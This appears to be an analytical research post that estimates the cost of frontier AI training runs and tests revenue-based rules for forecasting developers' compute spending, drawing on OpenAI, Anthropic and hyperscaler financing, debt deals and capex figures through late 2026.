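OpenAI trained GPT-4 on hardware that cost about $800 million to buy, but Cottier and colleagues put the cost of the final run at $40 million. They charge a run only for the value its chips lose while it lasts, plus electricity. Chips lose value because better ones arrive, and the paper sets the rate at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip is worth about 72% of its price after a year. The formula is

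*run cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10*

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and the last two terms multiply to 0.32.

The largest training runs of 2024 took roughly 3 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and Pilz and colleagues assume that a large run achieves 40% of that maximum. A run of this size therefore needs 210 million chip-hours, or 88 days on 100,000 chips. At Epoch AI's rates, each chip in Colossus cost about $36,000, including its share of servers and networking. The formula gives a cost of $280 million for the run, before electricity (own calculation).

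Renting the same chips at $1.50–3.00 an hour would cost $320–630 million. Cottier and colleagues also found that costs based on rental prices were about twice as high on average as those from their own method. Most later figures use rental prices, so they aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's $40 million, which would probably be nearer $80 million at rental prices.

Nobody appears to have published the cost of an individual training run from 2025 or 2026. If the cost of the largest run rose 3.5-fold a year after 2024, in line with Epoch AI's reported growth in training costs, it reached $1.1–2.2 billion in 2025 and $3.9–7.7 billion in 2026 at rental prices (own calculation). These figures are extrapolations, so they aren't evidence that the trend continued.

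### Final runs as a share of research compute

Research budgets offer a second way to estimate the later runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final runs with three companies' total spending on research compute. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $500 million of its $5 billion research compute budget on the final runs of released models. The other two companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in January 2026.

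| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each model's training operations using assumed chip efficiency and rental prices, and ran 50,000 simulations to estimate the uncertainty. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final-run cost. Excluding video models lowers MiniMax's final-run share to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. This is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on video. Z.ai's share could be too high because its filing counts only the compute it bought from other companies.

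Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax's share fits this expectation, but Z.ai's doesn't. Three companies are too few to show whether the expectation is right, but their figures suggest that 10–23% is a reasonable range for the share spent on final runs.

It is also lower than research from 2024 suggested. That year, Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model, including experiments and failed attempts, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. The shares above imply that companies use 4 to 10 times as much compute for research as for their final runs. The definitions differ, since a company's research budget also includes work that belongs to no particular model. But applying the older multiples to OpenAI's $5 billion would have predicted at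 least $1.25 billion for final runs in 2024, two and a half times the estimate (own calculation).

We calculated the final-run costs in the next table, in billions of dollars, by applying the range of 9.6–22.6% to the research budgets already tabulated. OpenAI's 2026 figure also assumes that research keeps its 2025 share of the planned $50 billion. Each figure covers all of a year's final runs, so the largest single run cost less.

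| | OpenAI 2024 | OpenAI 2025 | OpenAI 2026, plan | Anthropic 2024 | Anthropic 2025 | Anthropic 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Final runs* | *0.5* | *1.0–2.3* | *2.8–6.6* | *0.15–0.36* | *0.4–1.0* | *1.8–5.4* |
| Factor, s = 0.2 | 2.3–4.5 | 1.3–3.1 | 1.1–2.5 | 19–44 | 5.1–13 | 2.0–5.9 |
| Factor, s = 0.5 | 0.9–1.8 | 0.5–1.2 | 0.4–1.0 | 7.5–18 | 2.0–5.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Factor, s = 1 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.2–0.5 | 3.7–8.8 | 1.0–2.7 | 0.4–1.2 |

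For OpenAI's final training runs, s = 1 is too high every year and s = 0.2 is too low every year, but by much less than for total or research compute. Using a drug company's research share gives an error of a factor of 1.3–3.1 for final runs, compared with a factor of 14 for OpenAI's 2025 research compute. A forecast in early 2024 that OpenAI could afford to spend about half of its past revenue on final training runs would have been roughly right.

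The estimates for Anthropic are less reliable because they use a final-run share taken from other companies. By these estimates, final runs cost several times the previous year's revenue in 2024, when Anthropic sold very little, and about as much as the previous year's revenue by 2026. So final runs, too, can cost more than revenue if a company is young enough.

A constant final-run share cancels out of the formula for the carried-forward ratio and the trend benchmark, so their errors are the same as for research compute.

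### Would GPT-4 have been a good guide?

GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, 1.4 times OpenAI's 2022 revenue of $28 million. Applying that ratio to OpenAI's revenue in later years gives training cost forecasts that are far too high, but the size of the error depends on how the forecaster dates the training runs.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, so the ratio divides the run's cost by revenue from the same year. Applying it to 2024 revenue gives a forecast of 1.4 × $3.7 billion = $5.3 billion, 11 times the estimated cost of OpenAI's final runs that year. The 2025 forecast is $18.7 billion, 8 to 19 times too high. If GPT-4 cost $80 million at rental prices, these errors double.

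OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. A forecaster who dated it by release would have related its cost to the previous year's revenue, which moves every forecast a year later. The $5.3 billion then applies to 2025 and is 2 to 6 times too high, and the $18.7 billion applies to 2026 and is 3 to 7 times too high. The error reaches 37 times only if the 2026 forecast is compared with the $500 million of 2024, the highest published estimate (own calculations). The forecasts are therefore too high in every version, but "tens of times" too high only with rental prices or a comparison between different years.

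### Forecasts that did not use revenue

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report forecast that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 89 experts. The superforecasters' median answer was $35 million by the end of 2024. Hadshar compared the two forecasts in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. By 2023, the superforecasters' median was already clearly too low.

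The three forecasts in the next table cover slightly different costs. Cotra used 2020 dollars and rental prices, and expected the most expensive run to be for an unreleased model. Tournament participants forecast compute spending on the largest AI experiment, including unreleased models. Cottier and colleagues' trend covers hardware depreciation during a released model's final run, plus electricity, so the table compares it with half the rental cost. The trend starts from GPT-4 and grows 2.4-fold a year (own calculations).

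| Forecast | Amount | Estimated largest run at the end of 2024 | Underprediction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, for the end of 2024 | $35 million | $320–630 million | 9–18 |
| Cotra, for 2025 | $1 billion, or about $1.25 billion in 2025 dollars | $320–630 million | 0.25–0.5 |
| 2.4-fold yearly trend, to the end of 2024 | $190 million | $160–320 million | 0.8–1.6 |

Cotra's forecast looks more accurate if "2025" means the end of the year. By then the largest run would have cost $1.1–2.2 billion if costs had risen 3.5-fold, and her forecast falls inside that range. She also thought unreleased runs might be two to eight times as expensive as released ones, which is harder to check. The upper end is implausible for OpenAI in 2024, because eight times a $500 million run would have used $4 billion of a $5 billion research budget. If unreleased runs were only twice as expensive,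 her forecast would have been close to right even for the start of 2025.

In 2022 Cotra became less confident that anyone would train a $1 billion model by 2025, but her original forecast may have been more accurate than her revised one.

Many of the superforecasters multiplied what they believed to be the current cost by a modest factor. By the time the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 for more than $35 million. The superforecasters' median was therefore below what OpenAI had already spent, though outsiders could not have known this. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered the questions that Hadshar compared with Cotra's inputs.

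A forecast can get the level of spending right in one year and still get the growth rate wrong. Cotra assumed that spending on the largest run would double every two years from 2025 to 2040, which is 1.4-fold growth a year. The superforecasters' answers for 2024 and 2050 imply doubling every 8.4 years. If spending grew 3.5-fold a year, a forecast that was exact at the start of 2025 and then followed Cotra's rate would be too low by a factor of six at the start of 2027 (own calculation).

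The 2.4-fold trend did best, but it had the most recent starting point. Cottier and colleagues published it in May 2024, when GPT-4's successors were already in development. They extrapolated it to about $1 billion by the start of 2027. If costs grew 3.5-fold a year after 2024, that figure will be two to four times too low by their definition of cost. The paper's estimates are sensitive to Google's in-house chips, whose prices outsiders have to guess. Excluding those chips raises the growth rate from 2.4-fold to about 2.9-fold a year.

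Pilz and colleagues offer two reasons why training costs have risen faster than the 1.9-fold growth in cluster hardware costs. The first is that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, so each run uses up more of its cluster's life. The second, rising staff costs, can't explain the gap, because the 2.4-fold trend in training costs includes only hardware and electricity. Differences between the samples probably explain some of the gap. The supercomputer data include government machines, whose performance has grown more slowly than companies'. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the purchase cost of training hardware has grown 2.5-fold a year.

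### From factors to years

When spending grows by a factor *g* each year, an error of a factor *F* corresponds to

*years = ln F / ln g*

A tenfold error amounts to 1.8 years of growth at 3.5-fold a year. This figure depends heavily on the growth rate *g*, and cluster costs have grown more slowly than training costs. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which implies that the cost has grown 2.3-fold a year if the cost per gigawatt is constant. At that rate, a tenfold error in a cluster forecast amounts to 2.8 years, and at Pilz and colleagues' rate of 1.9-fold a year it amounts to 3.6 years (own calculations).

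| Forecast | Underprediction factor | Yearly growth | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Abilene 2026, s = 1 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.0 behind |
| OpenAI, Abilene 2026, s = 0.2 | 12 | 2.3 | 3.0 behind |
| Anthropic, New Carlisle 2026, s = 1 | 8.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 behind |
| Anthropic, New Carlisle 2026, s = 0.2 | 43 | 2.3 | 4.5 behind |
| OpenAI, final runs 2025, s = 1 | 0.3–0.6 | 3.5 | 0.4–1.1 ahead |
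| Superforecasters, end of 2024 | 9–18 | 3.5 | 1.8–2.3 behind |
| Cotra, 2025 | 0.25–0.5 | 3.5 | 0.6–1.1 ahead |

The growth of training compute is a better measure than the growth of spending for working out how far a spending error shifts an AI forecast, because compute grows through both higher spending and cheaper chips. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, so a budget forecast that is ten times too low puts the compute forecast 1.4 years behind (own calculation).

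The conversion also assumes that actual spending keeps growing at the same rate. If growth slows to 1.4-fold a year, the same tenfold error converts to almost seven years.

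## Finding what paid for spending above revenue

Part of the gap between Anthropic's compute spending and its previous year's revenue is due to timing. Sales grew so fast that the current year's revenue paid for much of the compute, and investors covered only the rest. The table shows the two amounts in billions of dollars (own calculations from the figures already tabulated).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–September 2026 |
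|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spending | 0.43 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 18.8 |
| Previous year's revenue | close to zero | 0.04 | 0.39 | 4.6 |
| Revenue in the same period | 0.04 | 0.39 | 4.6 | 33.2 |
| Compute that same-period revenue could not cover | 0.39 | 2.0 | 2.7 | none |

The compute spending that revenue didn't cover adds up to about $5.1 billion over three years, not counting salaries and other costs. In 2026 revenue exceeded compute spending by $14 billion, so the fixed-share rule's sixfold to eightfold miss that year isn't evidence of outside funding. But Anthropic had ordered most of that compute before it had the revenue, and its suppliers probably accepted the orders because it had rich backers.

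OpenAI depended on investors for longer. Its compute spending exceeded same-year revenue by about $3 billion in 2024 and $4 billion in 2025, and its total costs exceeded 2025 revenue by $21 billion (own calculations).

### Anthropic raised far more than it used

By 30 June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to its filing as quoted in the newsletter thezvi. Over its whole history, it had therefore spent only $9.4 billion more than its business brought in.

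AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists the larger share sales. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, when its revenue run rate was just over $5 billion, and $30 billion in February 2026, when its run rate was $14 billion. Those two rounds total $43 billion, more than the about $29 billion (own calculation) Anthropic spent on compute from 2023 to September 2026.

In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. It expected to receive about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that six suppliers (AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

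### Suppliers that invest in their customer

Critics call such deals circular, because a supplier's investment can come back to it as sales. Amazon bought $8.0 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes from 2023 to 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic's reported Amazon cloud bills for 2024 and the first nine months of 2025 total $4.0 billion (own calculation). Amazon's investment could have covered those bills in full, but Anthropic had other investors by then, and nobody can say whose money paid them.

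Later deals tie funding more closely to computing capacity. Amazon has offered Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion when Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply more than $20 billion of computing capacity, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

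Microsoft's investment in Anthropic would cover at most a sixth of what Anthropic owes Microsoft, and AMD's would cover at most a quarter of what Anthropic owes AMD (own calculations). The rest has to come from customers or other investors. Suppliers' investments can therefore explain how Anthropic got started, but not how it will pay for its current contracts.

### Following one deal

Anthropic also uses equipment that other companies buy with borrowed money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces a deal for more than 1 gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs and Broadcom produces.

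1. Anthropic commits to lease the chips for five years.
2. A company created for the deal, AI XPV Platform, arranges to borrow $34.5 billion from investors led by funds that Apollo manages.
3. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks of chips arrive, with around $24 billion due by summer 2027. AI XPV buys the racks and owns them.
4. Anthropic pays rent, and AI XPV uses it to pay interest and repay the loans.
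5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. The proceeds go to the lenders.

Senior lenders provide $30 billion and get their money back first, with Broadcom covering most of any shortfall. They earn 5.75% on $24 billion of the debt and one percentage point more than US Treasury bonds on the other $6 billion. Junior lenders provide $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection and earn 8.5%.

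If Anthropic defaulted after AI XPV had borrowed the full amount and repaid none of it, the losses would depend on how much the racks sold for (own calculations, in billions of dollars, ignoring interest and using Broadcom's reported maximum of $29 billion).

| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 4.5 |
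| 0 | 29 | 1 | 4.5 |

Disappointing revenue would hurt Anthropic's shareholders well before a default. Under a separate agreement from March 2026, Anthropic can cover eligible lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which compounds rather than being paid in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes can convert into shares at 85% of the market price. A $1 billion note left for five years would grow to $1.54 billion at 9% or $1.84 billion at 13%, and converting at the discount would turn each $1 billion of debt into shares worth $1.18 billion (own calculations).

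Five project companies took out separate loans, totaling about $15.2 billion, to build data centers for the chips with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent this capacity and supply it to Anthropic, and Google backs part of Fluidstack's rent. Even with that support, the debt for one of the sites, Lake Mariner, has an interest rate of 7.75%. Epoch AI thinks the rate partly reflects the risk of construction delays.

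These arrangements spread the cost over time. Repaying $34.5 billion over a five-year lease takes $6.9 billion a year before interest (own calculation), so Anthropic's compute spending in a given year includes only a fraction of what the lenders paid for the hardware.

### Why the totals for Anthropic's commitments differ

Published totals for what Anthropic has agreed to spend range from about $450 billion to $900 billion. The lowest comes from the Wall Street Journal's account of a draft prospectus, summarized in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. Other figures come from Reuters (carried by CNA), Fortune (cited in UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*) and MarketWatch (cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*). Anthropic left the total blank in its October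 filing and supplied it in November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the latest figure.

| Total | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Cloud contracts only: $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon, $31 billion with Microsoft, up to $86 billion with Nscale and Lambda, and others | Asianet Newsable, thezvi |
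| $518 billion | Six partners: the same Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts, $161 billion of Broadcom leases, up to $84.5 billion with xAI and over $20 billion with AMD | CNA |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of agreements, plus $125–150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028–2031 | UA.News |
| Over $600 billion | The $450 billion of cloud contracts plus over $160 billion of chip leases through Broadcom | Asianet Newsable |
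| About $800 billion | Potential spending under all known deals, including ones Anthropic could cancel | IBTimes UK, Tom's Hardware |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September 2026 | EconoTimes |

Compared with the $450 billion total, Reuters' $518 billion adds the Broadcom leases but leaves out Nscale and Lambda. Reuters reported that about 80% of its total was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, which matches the combined share of the Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom contracts (own calculation). Most of the xAI deal can be canceled with 90 days' notice.

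The totals also grew because Anthropic kept signing contracts. Between the September draft and the November filings, its commitment to Google rose from $111 billion to $121 billion and its commitment to Microsoft from $31 billion to $45 billion. Its possible spending with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion.

Even the official figure includes money Anthropic may never pay. Of the $895.4 billion in the 2 November filing, $213.8 billion is conditional or comes with termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). That leaves $681.6 billion (own calculation). Anthropic pays on the three big cloud contracts only as the suppliers deliver capacity (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026).

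The timing of payments matters more than the total for testing a spending rule. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, a figure unrelated to the Journal's $450 billion. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year, payments average $117 billion a year after that (own calculation). Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion would cover the first year's payments but not the later annual average.

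### What the large technology companies could afford

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also had cash from advertising, software, retail and ordinary cloud services, which OpenAI and Anthropic lacked. The next table compares their capital expenditure with AI revenue and with the size of the whole business. The capex figures come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* and cover all capex, not just AI. Their totals match a group that also includes Oracle. No consistent series of industry-wide AI revenue goes back to 2023, so the table uses the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the start of each year.

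| Year | Capex | Capex / AI run rate | Capex / previous year's total revenue | Capex / same year's operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $154 billion | no figure | 13% | 41% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | 115 | 19% | about 50% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 64 | 29% | about 70% |
| 2026, partly forecast | $777 billion | 26 | 47% | 92% (projected) |

Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it invests any. The investment bank Jefferies calculated the first and last percentages in that column, according to NewKerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). We calculated the other ratios, taking total revenue and the remaining cash flows from the five companies' annual reports.

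Total revenue predicted capex better than AI revenue did. Carrying forward the latest ratio of capex to total revenue gives forecasts that are too low by factors of 1.5 in 2025 and 1.6 in 2026. The same method with AI revenue gives forecasts that are too high by factors of 1.8 and 2.5. Using the previous year's operating cash flow does slightly better than using total revenue, with forecasts too low by factors of 1.4 and 1.5. Operating cash flow was about $380 billion in 2023, $480 billion in 2024 and $600 billion in 2025. The trend benchmark is more accurate than any of these, coming within 10% in both years (own calculations).

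Total revenue predicts capex poorly because it grew by 11–14% a year, while capex nearly doubled in 2026. A forecast that held capex at its 2023 share of revenue, 13%, would have been too low by a factor of 3.5 by 2026 (own calculation). The size of the established business helps explain why these companies could spend $154 billion when AI earned almost nothing, but it does not explain why their spending accelerated.

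Large technology companies' AI sales still cover little of their spending. Business Today's *AI boom's hidden bill* reports that Microsoft, Google and Amazon had $126 billion in cloud revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and that 85% of such revenue does not come from AI. The remaining $19 billion is about 11% of the $165 billion that large technology companies spent that quarter (own calculation).

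### Capex overtook cash flow on schedule

In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted growth trends to quarterly filings from Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Capex was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. On those trends, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Using different start dates for the cash-flow trend put the crossing between the second and fourth quarters.

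In the third quarter, the five companies spent $230 billion on capex and generated $199 billion of operating cash flow, according to Binance Research figures in CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI*. A crypto exchange's research arm is not an ideal source for this, but Alphabet's results point the same way. Its capex exceeded its operating cash flow by $9.07 billion, according to UA.News' *Alphabet reports negative free cash flow of $9.07 billion*.

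The company-level trends were too optimistic. Epoch AI had projected that capex would exceed cash flow in early 2027 at Alphabet, in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta and in the third quarter of 2028 at Microsoft. By the third quarter of 2026, only Microsoft still had enough cash flow to cover its capex. A single quarter can be misleading, though. Amazon, for example, collects much of its cash at the end of the year.

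The companies started raising money before the crossing. Alphabet sold $85 billion of shares and Amazon sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. By mid-October, companies had issued about $419 billion of AI-related dollar bonds in 2026, roughly 90% more than in all of 2025.

### When revenue becomes a limit

A developer's cash sets the constraint:

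*compute spending = revenue − other costs + new outside money + cash taken from reserves*

If investors stop providing money and the reserves run out, compute spending cannot exceed revenue minus other costs. Even then, the limit depends on the current year's revenue, not last year's.

Anthropic is a long way from that point. Its cash and short-term investments of $131.8 billion in September, plus the November share sales, total about $237 billion, a little over half of the $451.6 billion it expects to incur by the end of 2030. To cover the rest, it would need about $50 billion a year in revenue left after other costs (own calculations). That is well below October's run rate but more than Anthropic has ever had left over.

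Some contracts would make outside funding harder to get when revenue falls short. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo, and Broadcom's notes become more expensive if Anthropic misses its revenue conditions. In both cases, past sales affect how much Anthropic can spend, even though the cash comes from a supplier.

The other limit is the size of the whole industry. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than total AI capex by taking a larger share of the world's compute. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry.

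Keeping up fourfold yearly growth in compute would then require capex to more than double every year, even as chips get cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that capex might start at $1 trillion in 2027, or about 3% of US GDP. Three doublings would bring capex to $8 trillion in 2030, or 24% of GDP at its current size (own calculation). Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy, which would presumably also raise AI revenue.

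Analysts expect the growth to stop sooner. Vanguard reports a consensus forecast that capex will rise to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. But these forecasts have a poor record. The consensus for 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026).

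### Is financing the immediate limit?

Epoch AI argues that it is not, based on Anthropic's chip and data center deals. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and investors provided nearly $50 billion of debt for it. Much of that debt was arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. Junior lenders put in $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to repeat the arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of chips through 2028.

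The case is weaker than the total suggests, because Broadcom guaranteed 87% of the chip debt (own calculation). Investors mostly showed that they would lend against Broadcom's credit, and Broadcom can guarantee only a limited amount of debt. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, also warns that supplier guarantees can protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the financial system.

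A second Broadcom deal, announced in October 2026, gives some support to Epoch AI's view, because the financiers accepted more risk than in the first deal even though this one was larger. Banks and Blackstone agreed to finance $63 billion of equipment for Anthropic, and this time Broadcom's guarantee would top up their recovery to only 72.5% of the outstanding amount. If the equipment sold for half the outstanding amount after a default, Broadcom would pay 22.5% of that amount and the financiers would lose 27.5% (own calculation).

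Stock investors were less receptive by then. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% after its third-quarter results and Meta's fell 7%. Both companies had raised their spending plans when their capex already exceeded their cash flow. Oracle's capex had reached 174% of its operating cash flow, and its share price had fallen 36% by July. If share prices keep falling when capex rises, the large companies have a reason to slow their spending even while they can still borrow.

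In November, Anthropic nevertheless completed the largest share offering on record. It had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70–78 and sold about 980 million at $83. The shares closed 17% above that price on the first day, while US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The offering price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion including employees' stock awards, less than the $2 trillion under discussion in early October. Investors had become choosier and in some cases wanted a lower price, but a developer with Anthropic's growth could still raise more in a week than it had spent on compute in its history.

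## Testing rules based on expected revenue

Forecasts that set compute spending equal to the revenue a developer expected for the following year were within about a factor of two of actual spending in all four company-years with enough data. Forecasts that used the previous year's booked revenue instead were too low by factors of about 4 to 19 in those years. However, expected revenue did no better than the trend benchmark, and the result depends heavily on which revenue projection the forecaster uses.

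The expected-revenue rule is

*B(t) = k × revenue that the company expected, in year t, for year t+1*

A developer that follows an expected-revenue rule buys compute this year for the customers it hopes to have next year. The perfect-foresight version replaces expected revenue with actual revenue, so compute spending in year t is B(t) = k × R(t+1), where R(t+1) is the next year's revenue. Nobody could have used this version to forecast, because it requires revenue figures that didn't exist yet, but it tests whether a developer's spending stayed proportional to the following year's revenue.

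The ratios, forecasts and factors below are own calculations from the figures already tabulated and from the companies' reported projections.

### If buyers had known next year's revenue

| Compute spending divided by | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, next year's revenue | 1.1 | 0.52 | 0.13–0.14 |
| Anthropic, previous year's revenue | no figure | 59 | 19 |
| OpenAI, next year's revenue | 0.54 (rough) | 0.52 | 0.46–0.50 |
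| OpenAI, previous year's revenue | 71 (rough) | 6.2–12 | 4.6 |

Anthropic's last ratio uses the estimate of $53–56 billion for its 2026 revenue. If fourth-quarter revenue only equals the third quarter's, the ratio is 0.15. OpenAI's last ratio also uses an estimate. Its run rate rose from $21 billion at the end of 2025 to over $40 billion in August 2026. OpenAI's 2026 revenue would be about $34 billion if the run rate then stayed at $40 billion, and about $37 billion if it kept growing at the same pace. Faster growth in the autumn could raise the total to $45 billion and lower the ratio to 0.38.

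Ratios of compute spending to expected revenue are much more plausible as budget shares than ratios to past revenue. A company can plan to spend half of next year's revenue on compute, but it would not set a budget at 59 times last year's revenue.

For Anthropic, however, the forward-looking ratio was no steadier than the backward-looking one. Between 2024 and 2025 it fell by a factor of about four, while the backward-looking ratio fell by a factor of three. Spending tripled in 2025, and revenue in the following year grew twelvefold. A forecaster who knew Anthropic's 2026 revenue in advance and applied the 2024 ratio would have predicted $28–29 billion of compute spending for 2025, about four times the actual amount. Carrying forward the backward-looking ratio, which uses only past revenue, would have given a forecast three times too high.

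OpenAI's forward-looking ratio stayed close to one half, while its backward-looking ratio fell by a factor of 1.3–2.7 between 2024 and 2025. This is tentative support for the rule, because the 2023 figure is an extrapolation and 2025 spending could be anywhere from $14 billion to $20 billion. That range alone would move the ratio between 0.38 and 0.59.

### What the companies told investors

Most of the companies' projections leaked from investor presentations. *The Information* obtained several, and other outlets repeated its figures. In December 2023 Anthropic reportedly expected a run rate above $850 million by the end of 2024. In February 2025 it gave investors a base case of $2.2 billion in revenue for 2025 and $12 billion for 2027, with a high case of $34.5 billion for 2027, according to CNA's *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027*. The Decoder reported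 that by November 2025 Anthropic was projecting revenue of $15.2 billion for 2026, $38.9 billion for 2027 and up to $70 billion for 2028.

DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028'de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor* relays an October 2025 Reuters report that Anthropic was also aiming for a revenue run rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $20–26 billion in 2026. Growing from $9 billion to that range would mean booking roughly $14–16 billion over the year, which is consistent with the $15.2 billion projection. Mistaking the $26 billion, which The Tech Portal also reported, for booked revenue would lower k for 2025 from 0.48 to 0.28.

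*The New York Times* reported in September 2024 that OpenAI expected $11.6 billion in revenue in 2025. Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that the company expected $12.7 billion that year and $29.4 billion in 2026. Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează*, from May 2025, gives a similar figure for 2025, more than $12 billion.

| Projection | Reported | Projected | Outcome | Outcome / projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
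| Anthropic, run rate at end of 2024 | December 2023 | over $0.85 billion | $1 billion | up to 1.2 |
| Anthropic, 2025 revenue | February 2025 | $2.2 billion | $4.6 billion | 2.1 |
| Anthropic, run rate at end of 2025 | October 2025 | $9 billion | $9 billion | 1.0 |
| Anthropic, 2026 run rate | October 2025 | $20–26 billion | $81 billion by October | 3.1–4.1 |
| Anthropic, 2026 revenue | November 2025 | $15.2 billion | $53–56 billion (estimated) | 3.5–3.7 |
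| Anthropic, Q2 2026 revenue | first half of 2026 | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion | 1.06 |
| OpenAI, 2025 revenue | September 2024 | $11.6 billion | $13.1 billion | 1.13 |
| OpenAI, 2026 revenue | March 2025 | $29.4 billion | $34–37 billion (estimated) | 1.2–1.3 |

The second-quarter projection comes from Augment Pulse. Every outcome matched or beat its projection. OpenAI's projections were fairly accurate a year ahead, while Anthropic's were accurate a few months ahead but much too low for a year or more. Anthropic's 2026 revenue will exceed even its high case for 2027. Anthropic told investors in early 2025 that it would stop burning cash in 2027, but its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra.

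### Tenfold growth as the top of the range

Amodei said at a company conference in May that Anthropic's revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that he blamed the surge for Anthropic's shortage of compute. In a remark in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*, he said Anthropic had planned for anything from slight growth to tenfold growth. Tenfold was therefore the top of a range, although VentureBeat's shorter quote, that the company had tried to plan for "a world of 10x growth per year," makes it sound like a central forecast. Reading tenfold as the top of the range also fits better with the 3.2-fold growth Anthropic had projected to investors in November.

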